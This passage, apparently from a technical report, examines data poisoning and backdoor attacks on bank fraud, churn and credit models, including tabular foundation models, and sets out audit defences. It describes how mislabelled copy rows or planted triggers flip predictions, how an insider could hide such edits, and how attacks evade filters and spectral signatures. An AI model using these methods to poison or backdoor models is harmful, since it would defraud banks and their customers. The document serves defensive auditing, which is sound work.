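Fraud systems have this bias because blocked payments never go through. *SR-Fraud* (2026) explains that missed fraud can come to light later, but a wrongly blocked payment leaves no outcome that could reveal the mistake. A bank that labels all blocked payments as fraud may train its next model to repeat the current model's false alarms. Leaving out the blocked payments doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that, even without an attacker, repeated retraining on accepted cases alone can end arbitrarily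 far from the stable solution that full labels would give.

A simulated example in *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on company data, shows how unreliable past decisions can be as labels. A risk engine warned 659 couriers and deactivated 203 of them, 199 of whom were thieves. Of the 456 it never deactivated, 254 were also thieves. Training a model with all 456 labeled as honest would mislabel more than half of the 453 thieves. Every courier in this group was already under suspicion, so fraud would be far rarer among a bank's accepted payments.

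A bank can reduce false labels by waiting before it trains on accepted payments. Suppose half of all missed frauds come to light within 30 days and 90% within 90 days. After a 30-day wait, half would still be labelled "legitimate", compared with a tenth after 90 days. But a model that learns nothing from the last three months may miss new kinds of fraud. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that changes in the data are most likely to go undetected during this delay.

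One compromise is to add confirmed frauds to the training data immediately and hold back only the unconfirmed payments. The newest data would then contain too much fraud, so the bank would have to reweight the training examples to restore the true proportion.

### How often to retrain

Frequent retraining helps a bank respond to new kinds of fraud, and Lunghi and colleagues' 2023 review notes that a changing model is harder for an attacker to study. But frequent retraining also gives customers less time to report a fraudulent transaction before the bank trains the model on it.

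Paladini and colleagues found no substantial difference between retraining weekly and retraining every two weeks, with one main exception. When the bank used the neural network, a white-box attacker took between €728,843 and €913,697 with weekly retraining, compared with €461,355 to €555,422 with retraining every two weeks.

Ventura's master's thesis from the same university, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, reports a much larger difference. Its white-box attacker took 3.8 to 5.7 times as much from domestic customers under weekly retraining. The totals are hard to believe, since the largest is over €11 million from at most 15 customers in eight weeks, in a dataset where the average transfer was about €1,800.

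Ventura attributes the difference to faster poisoning, but weekly retraining also gave the white-box attacker twice as many rounds, because it attacked once per retraining. An attacker who starts with €100 and increases the amount by half each round takes about €810 in four rounds and about €4,930 in eight, even if the model learns nothing from the frauds.

The thesis's black-box attacks allow a better comparison because the attacker worked to a weekly schedule however often the bank retrained. In the main black-box test, the amounts taken from domestic customers under the two retraining schedules differed by less than 20% for all eight models. This suggests that most of the white-box difference came from the number of attempts, although the black-box attacker also had a weaker stand-in model.

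Retraining less often is unlikely to prevent this attack on its own. A bank can retrain weekly and still require every accepted payment to reach a minimum age before it counts as legitimate. The right age depends on the bank's data. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) reports that, in tests on data streams unrelated to fraud, removing the label delay improved results on some streams but worsened them on another.

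When a customer reports a fraud, the bank should recheck other recent payments from the same account and to the same payee before the next retraining. It can also audit the labels of a random sample of accepted payments, which helps estimate how much fraud it misses but is unlikely to expose an attack this small. If 100 of 476,000 payments were poisoned, a check of 1,000 random payments would have about a 19% chance of finding at least one.

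## Models that read labelled customer rows at prediction time

A tabular foundation model reads labelled rows as context when it makes a prediction, so anyone who can write to the table that supplies those rows can change the next prediction and then remove the false labels to hide the attack. If a bank instead uses a fraud model that it retrains every week, a false label has no effect until the next retraining.

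### How TabPFN and TabICL predict

TabPFN and TabICL, both pretrained on synthetic tables, read labelled rows at prediction time. To predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, a bank gives the model rows for perhaps 2,000 past customers with known outcomes, and the applicant's row. The model processes everything in one pass and returns a probability, without changing its parameters. The past customers' rows, or representations made from them, must stay available for every later prediction, as *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) points out.

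TabPFN's prediction amounts to a weighted vote. Each context row gets a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the predicted chance of default is the total weight of the rows labelled "defaulted". Suppose four past customers receive all the weight: 0.40 and 0.25 for two who repaid, and 0.20 and 0.15 for two who defaulted. The applicant's predicted chance of default is 0.35. If somebody changes the first customer's label to "defaulted", it becomes 0.75. (In the real model, changing a label also shifts the weights.)

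*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues at Morgan Stanley, 2026) checked this account on 49 datasets. In TabPFNv2, an older version, a vote using the weights from one layer had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's own probabilities. Making all the weights in that layer equal reduced accuracy from 87% to 49%.

TabICL turns each row into a vector. Biloš and colleagues could nearly reproduce its answers by averaging the vectors of each class and picking the class whose average is closest to the new row. This method was right 85.4% of the time, and TabICL was right 86.4% of the time. Experiments show that a single false row can poison TabICL, even though one row among a thousand barely moves an average.

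### A write that takes effect at once

A bank can freeze the context by choosing the rows once and using them for all later predictions. An attacker then has to insert a false row before the freeze, as with an ordinary training set. With a live context, the model reads rows at prediction time from a table that staff and programs are still updating.

Several current products and designs can create a live context. Some data platforms run a tabular foundation model as a database function, directly on the stored table. AI agents can assemble a context from a plain-language request. Retrieval systems pick the past rows most similar to each query, so they would always pick an exact copy of the query.

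A loan officer who records how old loans turned out could tamper with the prediction for a cousin's loan application. The officer would enter three fake closed loans with exactly the cousin's values and the outcome "repaid", request the prediction, and then delete the three rows. Neither the model nor the application would show any sign of tampering. If the bank kept no record of the labelled rows the model read, it couldn't reproduce the decision.

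Bank policies may overlook the labelled customer rows that a model reads at prediction time. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act distinguishes training data, which is used to fit a model's parameters, from input data, which the system uses to produce an output. The labelled rows have features of both, so a policy that protects "training data" should name them.

Protecting the context does not prevent evasion, in which the attacker changes only the query row. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) tested evasion in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, keeping the context clean and giving the attacker full access to the model. On credit-scoring data, TabPFNv2 and TabICL classified only 8.5% and 10.2% of the attacked rows correctly.

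### What one mislabelled copy can do

*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) is the most direct test of a targeted attack. The study used 30 public datasets with two classes and only numerical columns, and contexts of 432 to 2,400 rows. For each of 1,480 target rows, Alparslan replaced one to five randomly chosen context rows with exact copies of the target that had the wrong label. In the control, the copies had the true label. The attacker had to know the target's values and be able to write to the table, but did not need to know anything about the model.

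The table gives the share of originally correct predictions that the wrong copies flipped, with TabICL first and TabPFN second.

| Data | One copy | Two copies | Three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 30 datasets | 53% / 65% | 79% / 90% | 94% / 97% |
| Credit | 3% / 15% | 20% / 39% | 90% / 73% |
| Card fraud | 55% / 63% | 93% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Polish companies | 65% / 70% | 98% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

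The false label caused the flips, rather than the copying itself. Copies with the true label flipped only one prediction across all datasets, models and numbers of copies. A single copy with the true label also corrected 79% of TabICL's original errors and 84% of TabPFN's.

The area under the ROC curve on other rows changed by at most 0.001 on average, and by about 0.010 on the worst dataset, so a bank that monitors overall accuracy would see nothing unusual.

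The credit data was the most resistant of the three financial datasets, but only against one or two copies. With four copies, at least 98% of the credit predictions flipped in both models. Data that is hard to classify doesn't reliably protect a model, since a single copy received just 2% to 5% of TabPFN's vote on the credit data but about 40% on jannis, another dataset that was almost as hard for TabPFN to classify.

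The card fraud result is weak evidence of how often the attack hides fraud, because only five of the 30 target rows were frauds. Most of the flips after one copy must have turned legitimate payments into suspected fraud. After three copies, all the correctly predicted rows flipped, including the frauds.

A correctly labelled duplicate in the context can outweigh a mislabelled copy of the same row. Seventeen target rows already had an exact duplicate with the true label in the context, and adding one mislabelled copy changed none of their predictions. Few banks could rely on this protection, since two customers seldom match in every column.

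These averages come from 30 datasets that Alparslan chose partly because both models did well on them, so they aren't estimates for a typical bank table. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment. A bank can run it on its own data by planting copies in a test context.

### Two routes to the wrong answer

In TabICL, the copy changes the target's vector but not the class averages. Alparslan measured this change with the ratio *m* = cos(*z*, *μ*<sub>F</sub>)/cos(*z*, *μ*<sub>T</sub>), where *z* is the target's vector and *μ*<sub>F</sub> and *μ*<sub>T</sub> are the average vectors of the wrong and true classes. The cosine of two vectors rises towards 1 as their directions get closer, so *m* is above 1 when the target's vector points more towards the wrong class's average than the true class's.

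For predictions that flipped after one copy, *m* rose from 0.82 to 1.05 on average, while the class averages barely changed direction. After the attack, about 21 of the target's 25 nearest genuine rows had the wrong label, up from about one before it. The ratio *m* only approximates the model's decision, and about a quarter of the flipped predictions still had *m* below 1.

In TabPFN, the copy adds to the vote for the wrong label and also increases the weight of genuine rows with that label. In cases where one copy flipped the prediction, it held an average of 31% of the vote, too little to win alone. The share held by genuine rows with that label rose from 11% to 45%, bringing the total to about three-quarters. With three copies, the copies held 72%. Alparslan did not intervene inside the models, so these measurements don't explain why the weight shifts.

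The flipped predictions are often confident. After three copies, only 4% of TabPFN's vote remained for the true label. A bank that sends only borderline scores to a human reviewer would miss these cases. An investigator who can see the weights has a better chance of catching them, because a single copy had the largest weight of any row in 83% of the flipped predictions.

### Trained models follow false copies too

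Alparslan also trained three conventional models on the same poisoned rows.

| Model | Predictions flipped by one copy | Average area under the ROC curve without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 98.7% | 0.922 |
| TabPFN | 65% | 0.962 |
| TabICL | 53% | 0.958 |
| CatBoost | 52% | 0.930 |
| Logistic regression | 1.8% | 0.885 |

The random forest's settings explain its result. Each of its 100 trees is trained on a random sample of the rows, drawn with replacement, and any given row has about a 63% chance of being included (1 − (1 − 1/*n*)<sup>*n*</sup> for *n* rows). Each tree splits until every final group contains a single class. If a tree's sample includes the copy but no genuine duplicate, the target lands in the copy's group and gets its false label. About 63 of the 100 trees therefore vote for the wrong answer. A forest that requires many customers in each final group should be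 much harder to flip this way, though Alparslan tested only default settings.

Logistic regression gives each column one weight and fits those weights to all the rows together, so one false row in 2,400 hardly changes them. The false copy changed the predicted probability by a median of 0.003. Using one weight per column also makes the model less accurate when the true pattern isn't a simple weighted sum. On the Polish company data, its area under the ROC curve was 0.80, compared with 0.98 for TabICL and 0.99 for TabPFN.

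A model that resists one copied row may still be vulnerable to other attacks. Five copies flipped 56% of logistic regression's correct predictions on the card fraud data. In the bank-transfer simulations by Paladini and colleagues, logistic regression was among the models that lost the most money to an attacker with limited knowledge. A bank might reasonably choose logistic regression where it is accurate enough, but should still control who can change its data.

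The main difference between the models is therefore timing, since a bank can check new rows before it trains a random forest on them.

### Triggers planted in context rows

An attacker who copies a target row must know its values in advance. A backdoor attacker doesn't need to, because any later row can carry the trigger. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) planted triggers in contexts of 2,000 rows taken from two datasets of computer network traffic. They labelled the triggered rows "benign", then measured how often the models classified malicious traffic that carried the trigger as benign.

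With ten triggered rows in the context, a poison rate of 0.5%, the attack success rate on one dataset was 0.959 for TabPFN-2.5 and 0.997 for TabICL. On the other dataset, the rates were 1.000 and 0.997, respectively. Both models stayed above 99.8% accuracy on ordinary traffic even when a fifth of the first dataset's context was poisoned.

The trigger was very conspicuous because it set the chosen columns to ten standard deviations above their average. A column with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 50 would show 600. A range check would often catch this, although a few real customers may have balances that extreme. Nassiri and colleagues also list weaker triggers, down to a quarter of a standard deviation, but don't report separate success rates for them.

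The data was also unlike a bank's. All the models classified clean traffic almost perfectly, whereas the churn and loan models in earlier experiments were wrong about a third of the time. The results show that a context can carry a backdoor, but a bank can't use them to estimate how many rows an inconspicuous trigger would need in its own table.

In the same study, the researchers trained XGBoost only on clean rows, so it had no trigger to learn, unlike in the earlier experiments on poisoned tables. Its attack success rate of zero therefore does not show whether it is robust.

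### Attacks on overall accuracy

An attacker without a chosen target gains much less from each false row. Biloš and colleagues flipped the labels of "hubs", the context rows closest on average to their neighbours, which lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points for TabPFNv2 and 3.3 for TabICLv2. A single mislabelled row at the centre of a class lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points, which is within the range of chance. Alparslan used no more false rows, but placed each copy exactly at the target's position.

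Biloš and colleagues attribute the hub losses to the way tabular foundation models compare rows, partly because a conventional neural network trained on the same poisoned data lost only 2.8 points. But XGBoost lost 4.8 points, so the experiment doesn't show that tabular foundation models are unusually sensitive to this attack.

Replacing every value with its rank in its column did more damage, lowering TabPFNv2's score by 8.0 points and TabICLv2's by 10.1. Someone who controls the program that prepares the context could make this change without altering any labels, but ordinary monitoring should detect it.

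Nassiri and colleagues tested a more restricted attacker, who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context. Accuracy did not fall systematically when rows close to the opposite class made up as much as 20% of the context. They tested only one selection rule and did not try to flip a particular customer's prediction, so a bank should still control who selects the rows.

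### Controlling and recording the context

Alparslan argues that write access to the context's source amounts to access to the model's predictions, and should be limited just as strictly. Most staff only need to read the table. The bank should also restrict changes to any program that selects or transforms the rows. If an employee must record outcomes, a second person could approve each new row before it enters the context. That employee should not be able to request predictions for cases in which they have an interest.

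Freezing the context and replacing it on a schedule gives the bank time to check new rows, but the model then uses slightly older data. The bank could also require every row to match a real account in its ledger. This would exclude the loan officer's three invented loans, but it might not catch a false label on a real loan.

The bank also needs to be able to recover the context the model read for each decision. Saving 2,400 rows for each of 50,000 daily predictions would mean storing 120 million rows a day. A table that keeps its past versions needs less storage, because for each prediction the bank records only the table version, which rows were selected and the version of the program that prepared them. Nobody who can edit the table should be able to delete its history. This record helps investigators and may deter an insider who knows that deleting a row won't hide it.

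Old contexts contain customer data, so they need protection too. *TabPATE* (2026) shows that predictions can reveal whether a person's record is in the context. It replaces the real rows with synthetic ones and sets a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect them. That limit might also reduce the effect of a single poisoned record, but the paper tested the method for privacy, not poisoning.

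### Checking for duplicates before each prediction

Alparslan's detection method compares the query row with every context row and raises an alarm if any context row matches it in all columns. It ignores labels and needs no model or threshold. The check must run before every prediction because the bank doesn't know which customer an attacker will target. It must also examine the exact rows that go to the model, or somebody could add a copy of the query row between the check and the prediction.

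The check found every planted copy in the experiment. Without an attack, it raised an alarm for 2.1% of rows on average, but three datasets accounted for over 90% of that figure. Their rates were 29% for mammography, 19% for wine and 9% for spam. The rates on the financial datasets were zero for credit, 0.1% for card fraud and 0.7% for Polish companies. At 0.7%, 50,000 predictions a day would produce 350 alarms. A larger context, or one with rounded values and fewer columns, would probably produce more.

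Reviewing duplicates only when their labels conflict would miss most planted copies, because a planted copy is usually the only match and has no other label to conflict with. A better way to reduce the workload may be to repeat the prediction without the matching rows and send the case to a reviewer only if the decision changes, though no one seems to have tested this.

The main weakness of a check for exact copies is that an attacker can evade it by changing a balance by one cent, and the altered row may well still flip the prediction. Alparslan did not measure how far a copy can differ from its target before the attack fails. A bank can measure this on its own data by planting copies that differ from the target by increasing amounts. If the attack still works with copies that differ from the target as much as many genuine customers do, a check broad enough to catch them will produce too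 many false alarms to be useful.

The check would also miss a backdoor like the one Nassiri and colleagues planted, because triggered rows share only a few values with the query.

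## Auditing the training data

An audit of training data should begin with checks that have definite answers and only then turn to statistical tests. For example, a bank can check its own ledger to see whether a customer stopped paying. Explaining why a certain merchant code is associated with customers leaving is harder, because the association could reflect an attack or a real habit. Statistical tests are also easier to interpret once the auditor knows where every row came from.

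### Freeze the data and trace every label

The auditor first copies the dataset to storage that nobody can edit and computes a cryptographic hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint of its contents. Under a standard method such as SHA-256, changing a single label produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to alter a file and keep its old hash. People who can edit the data should not have access to the log where the hashes are kept. The training program should recompute the hashes when it starts and stop if any differ.

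Hashing detects changes made between the audit and the training run. It can't detect earlier tampering, because a poisoned file has as valid a hash as a clean one. False alarms usually come from formatting. Exporting the same records in a different order, or writing an amount as 12.5 instead of 12.50, changes the hash, so the auditor should standardize row order and number formats before hashing. The programs that turn raw records into training rows need hashes too, because someone could change the labels at that step without touching the raw files.

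Next, the auditor needs to trace each row to its source, the batch it arrived in, the person or program that wrote it, and the version of the rule that produced its label. This information should come from system logs, since an insider who can edit a row can probably edit a "source" column as well. Any row that can't be traced should stay out of the training set until it can be.

The auditor then recomputes each label from the ledger and compares it with the stored one. Suppose 600 of 100,000 labels don't match. If the mismatches are spread across every branch and month, the likely causes are late-posted payments, refunds and merged accounts. If 550 of them came from one employee's import, the bank has reason to investigate that import.

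This step catches false labels but not clean-label poisoning, and it can't test purchased records for which the bank has no ledger. For those, the auditor can check the supplier's labels for customers who also appear in the bank's own data. A supplier who expects this check could falsify only the other records, so correct labels for the shared customers are only partial evidence that the rest are correct.

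### Ranges, formats and repeated rows

Valid ranges should come from business rules that the auditor writes down before looking at the data. If the auditor instead uses the highest value in the column as the limit, an attacker's entry of 66 years with the bank becomes the maximum and passes. Some rules should compare columns, for example by checking that a customer's years with the bank don't exceed their age. The auditor should also limit the length of text fields and search them for invisible characters and for letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones.

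These checks stop the out-of-range trigger that needed only 37 rows in the experiments by Pleiter and colleagues, but they can't find a trigger made of ordinary values. A typical false alarm is a placeholder, such as 999 for an unknown age, or a real customer who is 104. The auditor should still compare the labels of rows containing the placeholder with those of other rows, because a value that people routinely ignore would make a convenient trigger.

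To find duplicates, the auditor groups rows that match in every column except the label. A group with two different labels may contain a mislabelled copy of a real customer. The check misses a copy that differs by one cent, so it's worth repeating after rounding the amounts. It also misses a false copy whose original isn't in the dataset. Honest customers' rows will often match in a table with a few coarse columns, and the same customer may appear twice because the bank used data from two overlapping six-month periods.

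An audit should also count repeated rows with the same label. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, showed that an attacker can make all the poisoned records copies of a few distinct points, only two for some linear models, and do as much damage as with more varied records. Hundreds of identical customers would be easy to notice, but an attacker could vary them slightly.

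### Codes and phrases with an unusual tie to one label

The link between a trigger and its label should be visible in the training data. Suppose 20% of customers in a dataset left, and one merchant code appears in the sequences of 40 customers, 30 of whom are labeled "left". If the code were unrelated to leaving, the expected count would be 40 × 0.2 = 8, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 2.53. The observed count is 22 higher, or 8.7 standard deviations above the expected count.

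The general formula for this score is *z* = (*p̂* − *p*)/√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of sequences with the code, *p̂* is the share of those sequences with the label, and *p* is the label's share in the whole dataset. With only 40 sequences, the exact binomial probability is more reliable than the score. The chance of 30 or more "left" labels among 40 is about one in nine trillion.

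An auditor who tested 344 codes, the number in the churn data of Ermilova and colleagues, at a 1% significance level would flag three or four harmless codes on average by chance. The Bonferroni correction reduces these false positives by dividing the 1% by the number of tests. Pairs of codes made more consistent triggers than single codes in their experiments, and the correction matters more for pairs because 344 codes form 58,996 of them.

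| What the auditor tests | Number of tests | Highest probability that counts as unusual | "Left" labels needed among 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single codes | 344 | 0.000029 | 20 |
| Pairs of codes | 58,996 | 0.00000017 | 24 |

A code or pair with 30 "left" labels passes either cut-off. But larger combinations soon become too numerous to test in full, with 6.7 million sets of three codes and about 39 billion sets of five. Ermilova and colleagues needed four or five codes when they built triggers from common ones. An auditor can limit the test to combinations that occur in, say, ten or more sequences, and can separately test the last two codes of each sequence, where Ermilova and colleagues' attacks put the trigger.

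A high score doesn't prove an attack. The code would have the same 30 out of 40 and the same score of 8.7 if it belonged to international removal firms, whose customers close their accounts because they are emigrating. In a large dataset, even trivial differences can produce high scores. If 200,000 customers use a supermarket code and 20.5% of them leave, instead of the expected 20%, the score is 5.6, well past the cut-off for 344 tests.

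In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) ran the test with the same correction on 28,000 words from a public collection of sentence pairs. A very large number of words had a detectable tie to one label because of how people had written the sentences. The highest-scoring words included "for", "to" and "near". Gardner and colleagues also show that collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove such a bias and makes it easier to detect, so a bank with millions of customers should expect a long list of these ties.

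The auditor can shorten the list by ranking codes by both score and size of difference, then tracing the rows behind each one. The emigrants' records will come from many branches and years, and their labels will match the ledger. A planted code is more likely to come through one supplier, one employee or a group of accounts opened in the same week.

The test is much weaker when the attacker wants the common label. With a base rate of 80% "stayed", a code must appear in 47 sequences, all labelled "stayed", before the test flags it at the cut-off for 344 codes. If 99.8% of payments are legitimate, a phrase must appear in more than 5,200 payments, all labelled "legitimate". The test would therefore miss a fraudster who planted a phrase in 100 relabelled frauds.

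Comparing only flagged payments can help here. Suppose investigators eventually clear 40% of the payments that the fraud system flags. A phrase that appears in 12 flagged payments, all of them cleared, already passes the same cut-off. This comparison would catch an insider who relabels flagged frauds, but it would miss frauds that the system never flagged.

### How well the test finds planted text

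In *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) used the score to filter training data for text classifiers. They poisoned 20% of the training texts in four public datasets, then deleted every text containing a word with an extreme score (about 18 standard deviations from the average). When the trigger was a few rare words or a fixed sentence, the filter found essentially every poisoned text. It also deleted up to 25% of the clean texts, though less than 6% in most of these tests.

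A third attack rewrote texts to give them an unusual grammatical structure, with no fixed trigger word. On a collection of news articles, the word test missed 26% of the poisoned texts. Adding a test of sentence structure reduced this to 7%, but the remaining poisoned articles, roughly 1,600 out of 21,600, were evidently enough for the backdoor to work 99.5% of the time. An auditor who confirms a trigger should therefore exclude every record that contains it and everything else from the same source, not just the rows with the highest scores.

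The 20% poison rate is far higher than an attacker would need, and the test was less dependable on one dataset at a low rate. When the grammatical attack poisoned 1% of a set of film reviews, the test missed 17% of the poisoned texts and deleted 19% of the clean ones. *BITE* (2022), a paper on attacking text classifiers, uses the same score to choose trigger words. An attacker could in principle spread the effect over several words and keep each word's score below an auditor's cut-off.

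### Spectral signatures

Some triggers leave no single value or word to count. Spectral signatures are a way to look for poisoned rows in the vectors that a trained neural network computes from its inputs. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, developed the method for images, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models that read program code. It works as follows:

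1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take all the rows with one label and record the vector *R*(*x*) that a late layer of the network computes for each row.
3. Subtract the average of these vectors from each one.
4. Find the direction *v* along which the resulting vectors vary most.
5. Give each row the score ((*R*(*x*) − average) · *v*)², which is large for rows far from the average in that direction.
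6. Remove the rows with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned rows the auditor thinks plausible.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on what is left.

Suppose ten rows are labelled "left" and two of them are poisoned. The eight clean rows have values near 0 along *v*, and the two poisoned rows have values near 10. The average is 2, so the clean rows score about 4 and the poisoned rows about 64. If the auditor assumed that two rows were poisoned, the method removes three rows, including both poisoned rows and one clean row.

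The poisoned rows separate because the trigger is such a strong clue to the label that the network amplifies it. Tran and colleagues found that the method worked very well on the learned vectors but failed on the raw images, where the signal was too weak. After they added 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000, one round of removal left at most seven of them, and the retrained networks were about as resistant to the trigger as networks trained on clean data.

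Their theory shows why a low poison rate makes detection harder. The method is guaranteed to separate poisoned from clean examples if the squared distance between the two groups' average vectors is at least 6*σ*²/*ε*, where *σ* measures the spread within each group and *ε* is the poisoned share of the class. The guarantee requires the averages to be 7.7*σ* apart when the share is 10%, 24*σ* at 1%, and 245*σ* at 0.01%. The method can still succeed at smaller distances.

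Pleiter and colleagues found that spectral signatures worked best of the three defences they tried on tabular data. They computed scores from the 64 numbers that feed the last layer of TabNet, one of their neural networks, and plotted them. Poisoned rows mostly formed a separate group, but the gap was less clear for the in-range trigger on the forest data, and the groups overlapped on the particle physics data.

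The next test assumed an attacker who knew about the defence. Instead of the most common values in the whole table, this attacker used the most common values among rows that already had the target label. The defence then mostly failed to separate poisoned rows from clean ones. Poisoned rows in the forest data were still distinguishable, but one clean class looked similar, so an auditor could easily have flagged the wrong class. At a bank, the rows behind such a false alarm might belong to a real subgroup of customers, such as students or small businesses.

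CatBack, the attack that shifts categorical and numerical columns together, was also hard to detect. Tajalli and colleagues favoured the defender by revealing the true poison rate of 2% and using the attack settings they considered easiest to detect. They report that CatBack still evaded spectral signatures, in over 78% of cases according to their introduction and more than 75% according to the detailed section. The defence did best on the bank marketing data, the smallest of the five datasets. In most cases, the target class's scores looked the same as those of the other classes, so the procedure deleted clean rows from every class without finding the poison.

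The method does no better on other kinds of data. A version that He and colleagues tested on text missed between 51% and 81% of the poisoned examples. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), which used correctly labelled images without a visible trigger, the method flagged 135 of 800 images in a class with 100 poisoned ones. In most tests, none of the flagged images were poisoned, even though the defender knew which class to examine.

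Boosted trees don't compute a vector of this kind, so a bank that uses them would have to train a neural network on the same table just for the audit. The removal rule also fails when one label is rare. The card fraud dataset that Tajalli and colleagues used has fewer than 600 genuine frauds, and a 2% poison rate means about 4,600 poisoned training rows. An auditor who removed 1.5 times that number from each class would delete every row labelled "fraud". It is safer to use the scores to choose rows for review.

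### Outlier removal and attacks that survive it

Many data teams already run outlier detectors, which flag rows unlike the rest. Tajalli and colleagues tried two common ones on data poisoned with CatBack. Isolation Forest splits the data at random and flags the rows that it can isolate in a few splits. DBSCAN groups rows that have many close neighbours and flags the rest.

| Dataset | Detector | Poisoned rows caught | Clean rows flagged |
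|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Isolation Forest | 0 of 520 | 520 of 25,528 |
| Census income | DBSCAN | 94 of 520 | 14,204 of 25,528 |
| Forest types | Isolation Forest | 0 of 9,296 | 9,296 of 455,513 |
| Forest types | DBSCAN | 2,123 of 9,296 | 63,079 of 455,513 |

(The paper gives DBSCAN an F1 score of 0.0143 on the forest data, but these counts imply about 0.057, which is still very poor.)

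Isolation Forest caught fewer poisoned rows than random selection would have. Flagging 520 census rows at random would have caught about ten poisoned ones, and flagging 9,296 rows from the forest dataset would have caught about 186. DBSCAN flagged 56% of the clean census rows but only 18% of the poisoned ones. The poisoned rows were apparently more ordinary than the clean ones, which makes sense because CatBack pulls values towards the most common ones. An audit that reviewed only outliers would have been less likely to examine a poisoned row than a clean one.

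Koh and colleagues showed how far a well-informed attacker can take this. They tested five filters, each of which discards the most suspicious training points by a different measure:

- distance from the average of the point's class
- distance from that average along the line between the two class averages
- distance from the nearest neighbours
- how badly a model trained on all the data fits the point
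- how far the point lies outside the main directions of variation in the data

Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% and a film review classifier's from 12% to 29%, even with filters screening the training data. To evade the nearest-neighbour filter, the attacker placed poisoned points close together so that each had near neighbours. A few added points barely change the limits set by filters based on class averages, so the attacker could treat those limits as fixed and search for the most harmful points within them.

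These attacks had advantages that a real attacker might lack. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method, and the models were linear. The attacks were also meant to raise the overall error, which a bank would probably notice, rather than to plant a backdoor. In the same experiments, older attacks that were not designed to evade the filters all failed to get past them. An outlier filter is therefore worth running to catch careless attacks, but a clean result is only weak evidence that nobody has poisoned the data.

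Automatically deleting outliers can also remove data from very wealthy customers, recent immigrants and people who run a business from a personal account. A model trained without this data will probably serve them worse, so the auditor should send outliers to a reviewer and delete only those with a confirmed fault.

### Label-error detection and influence estimates

Label-error detection looks for rows whose labels are unlikely given similar rows. The auditor splits the data into, say, five parts, trains a model on four of them and predicts the labels of the fifth, then repeats this for the other parts so that every row has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it. If the model gives a row labelled "stayed" a 97% chance of leaving, the auditor flags that row for checking.

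Comparing labels with a model's predictions can help find flipped labels that an attacker has scattered among ordinary customers, provided the model is accurate. A churn model that is right 64% of the time would disagree with about 1,400 of 3,890 correct labels. Flagging only confident disagreements shortens that list but also misses many of the flipped labels. The typical false alarm is a correctly labeled customer who did something unexpected, and a model trained without such customers would underestimate how much customer behavior varies.

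A backdoor can go undetected because the model learns the trigger from some poisoned rows and applies it to the others. If 37 rows share a trigger and a false label, about 30 of them will be in the four parts used for training. The model then confidently predicts the false label for the other seven, so none of them looks like an error. Koh and colleagues similarly note that the poisoned points in their own attacks do not necessarily fit the poisoned model badly.

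An auditor can split the data by source, train a model on every supplier except one, and compare its predictions with that supplier's labels. If a trigger appears only in the held-out supplier's data, the model won't have learned it, so its predictions should disagree with the false labels. This won't help if the attacker has planted rows in several sources, and an honest supplier with unusual customers will also look suspicious.

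Influence estimates identify the training rows that contributed most to a prediction. Measuring a row's influence exactly requires removing it, retraining the model and seeing how the prediction changes, so a million rows would take a million retrainings. If a model's error varies smoothly with its parameters, an approximation needs only one trained model. Removing row *i* changes the error on a chosen case by roughly (1/*N*) *g*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*ᵢ, where *N* is the number of rows. The terms *g* and *g*ᵢ describe how the errors on the case and on the row respond to small changes in the parameters, and *H* describes how the training error curves. A large negative value means that the row has been making the prediction worse.

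Tran and colleagues point out that influence estimates don't apply directly to backdoors, because a backdoored model makes no unusual errors on ordinary cases. The auditor therefore has no wrong prediction to trace. The estimates become useful once somebody has found a suspicious decision, such as an approved loan that nobody can explain. They may still produce false alarms, since the most influential rows for an unusual customer often belong to the few honest customers who resemble that customer.

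Poisoned rows can also hide each other's influence. Suppose a table contains three mislabelled copies of a customer's row, and any two are enough to flip the prediction for that customer. An auditor who removes one copy will still see the wrong prediction, and might conclude that the copy hardly mattered.

Removing whole groups avoids much of this problem. An auditor with 20 data sources can retrain the model 20 times, leaving out one source each time, and compare the predictions for the suspicious cases. This also works for boosted trees, to which the formula doesn't apply. Neither Pleiter and colleagues nor Tajalli and colleagues tested label-error detection or influence estimates on their poisoned tables. A bank that relies on either method should therefore first plant a harmless trigger in a copy of its own data and check whether the method detects it.

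### How many rows to review by hand

A reviewer should examine the rows flagged by the earlier tests and a random sample of the rest, since some poisoned rows may have passed every test. If a share *p* of the unflagged rows is poisoned, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one poisoned row is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a 95% chance, *n* must be ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*), or about 3/*p* when *p* is small.

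Reviewers catch a bad row only if it is in the sample and they recognize it. If they recognize only one bad row in five, the effective rate is *p*/5 and the sample must be about five times as large.

| Poison rate | Rows needed to draw at least one bad row | Rows needed if reviewers recognize one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 149 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,497 |
| 0.01% | about 29,960 | about 149,800 |

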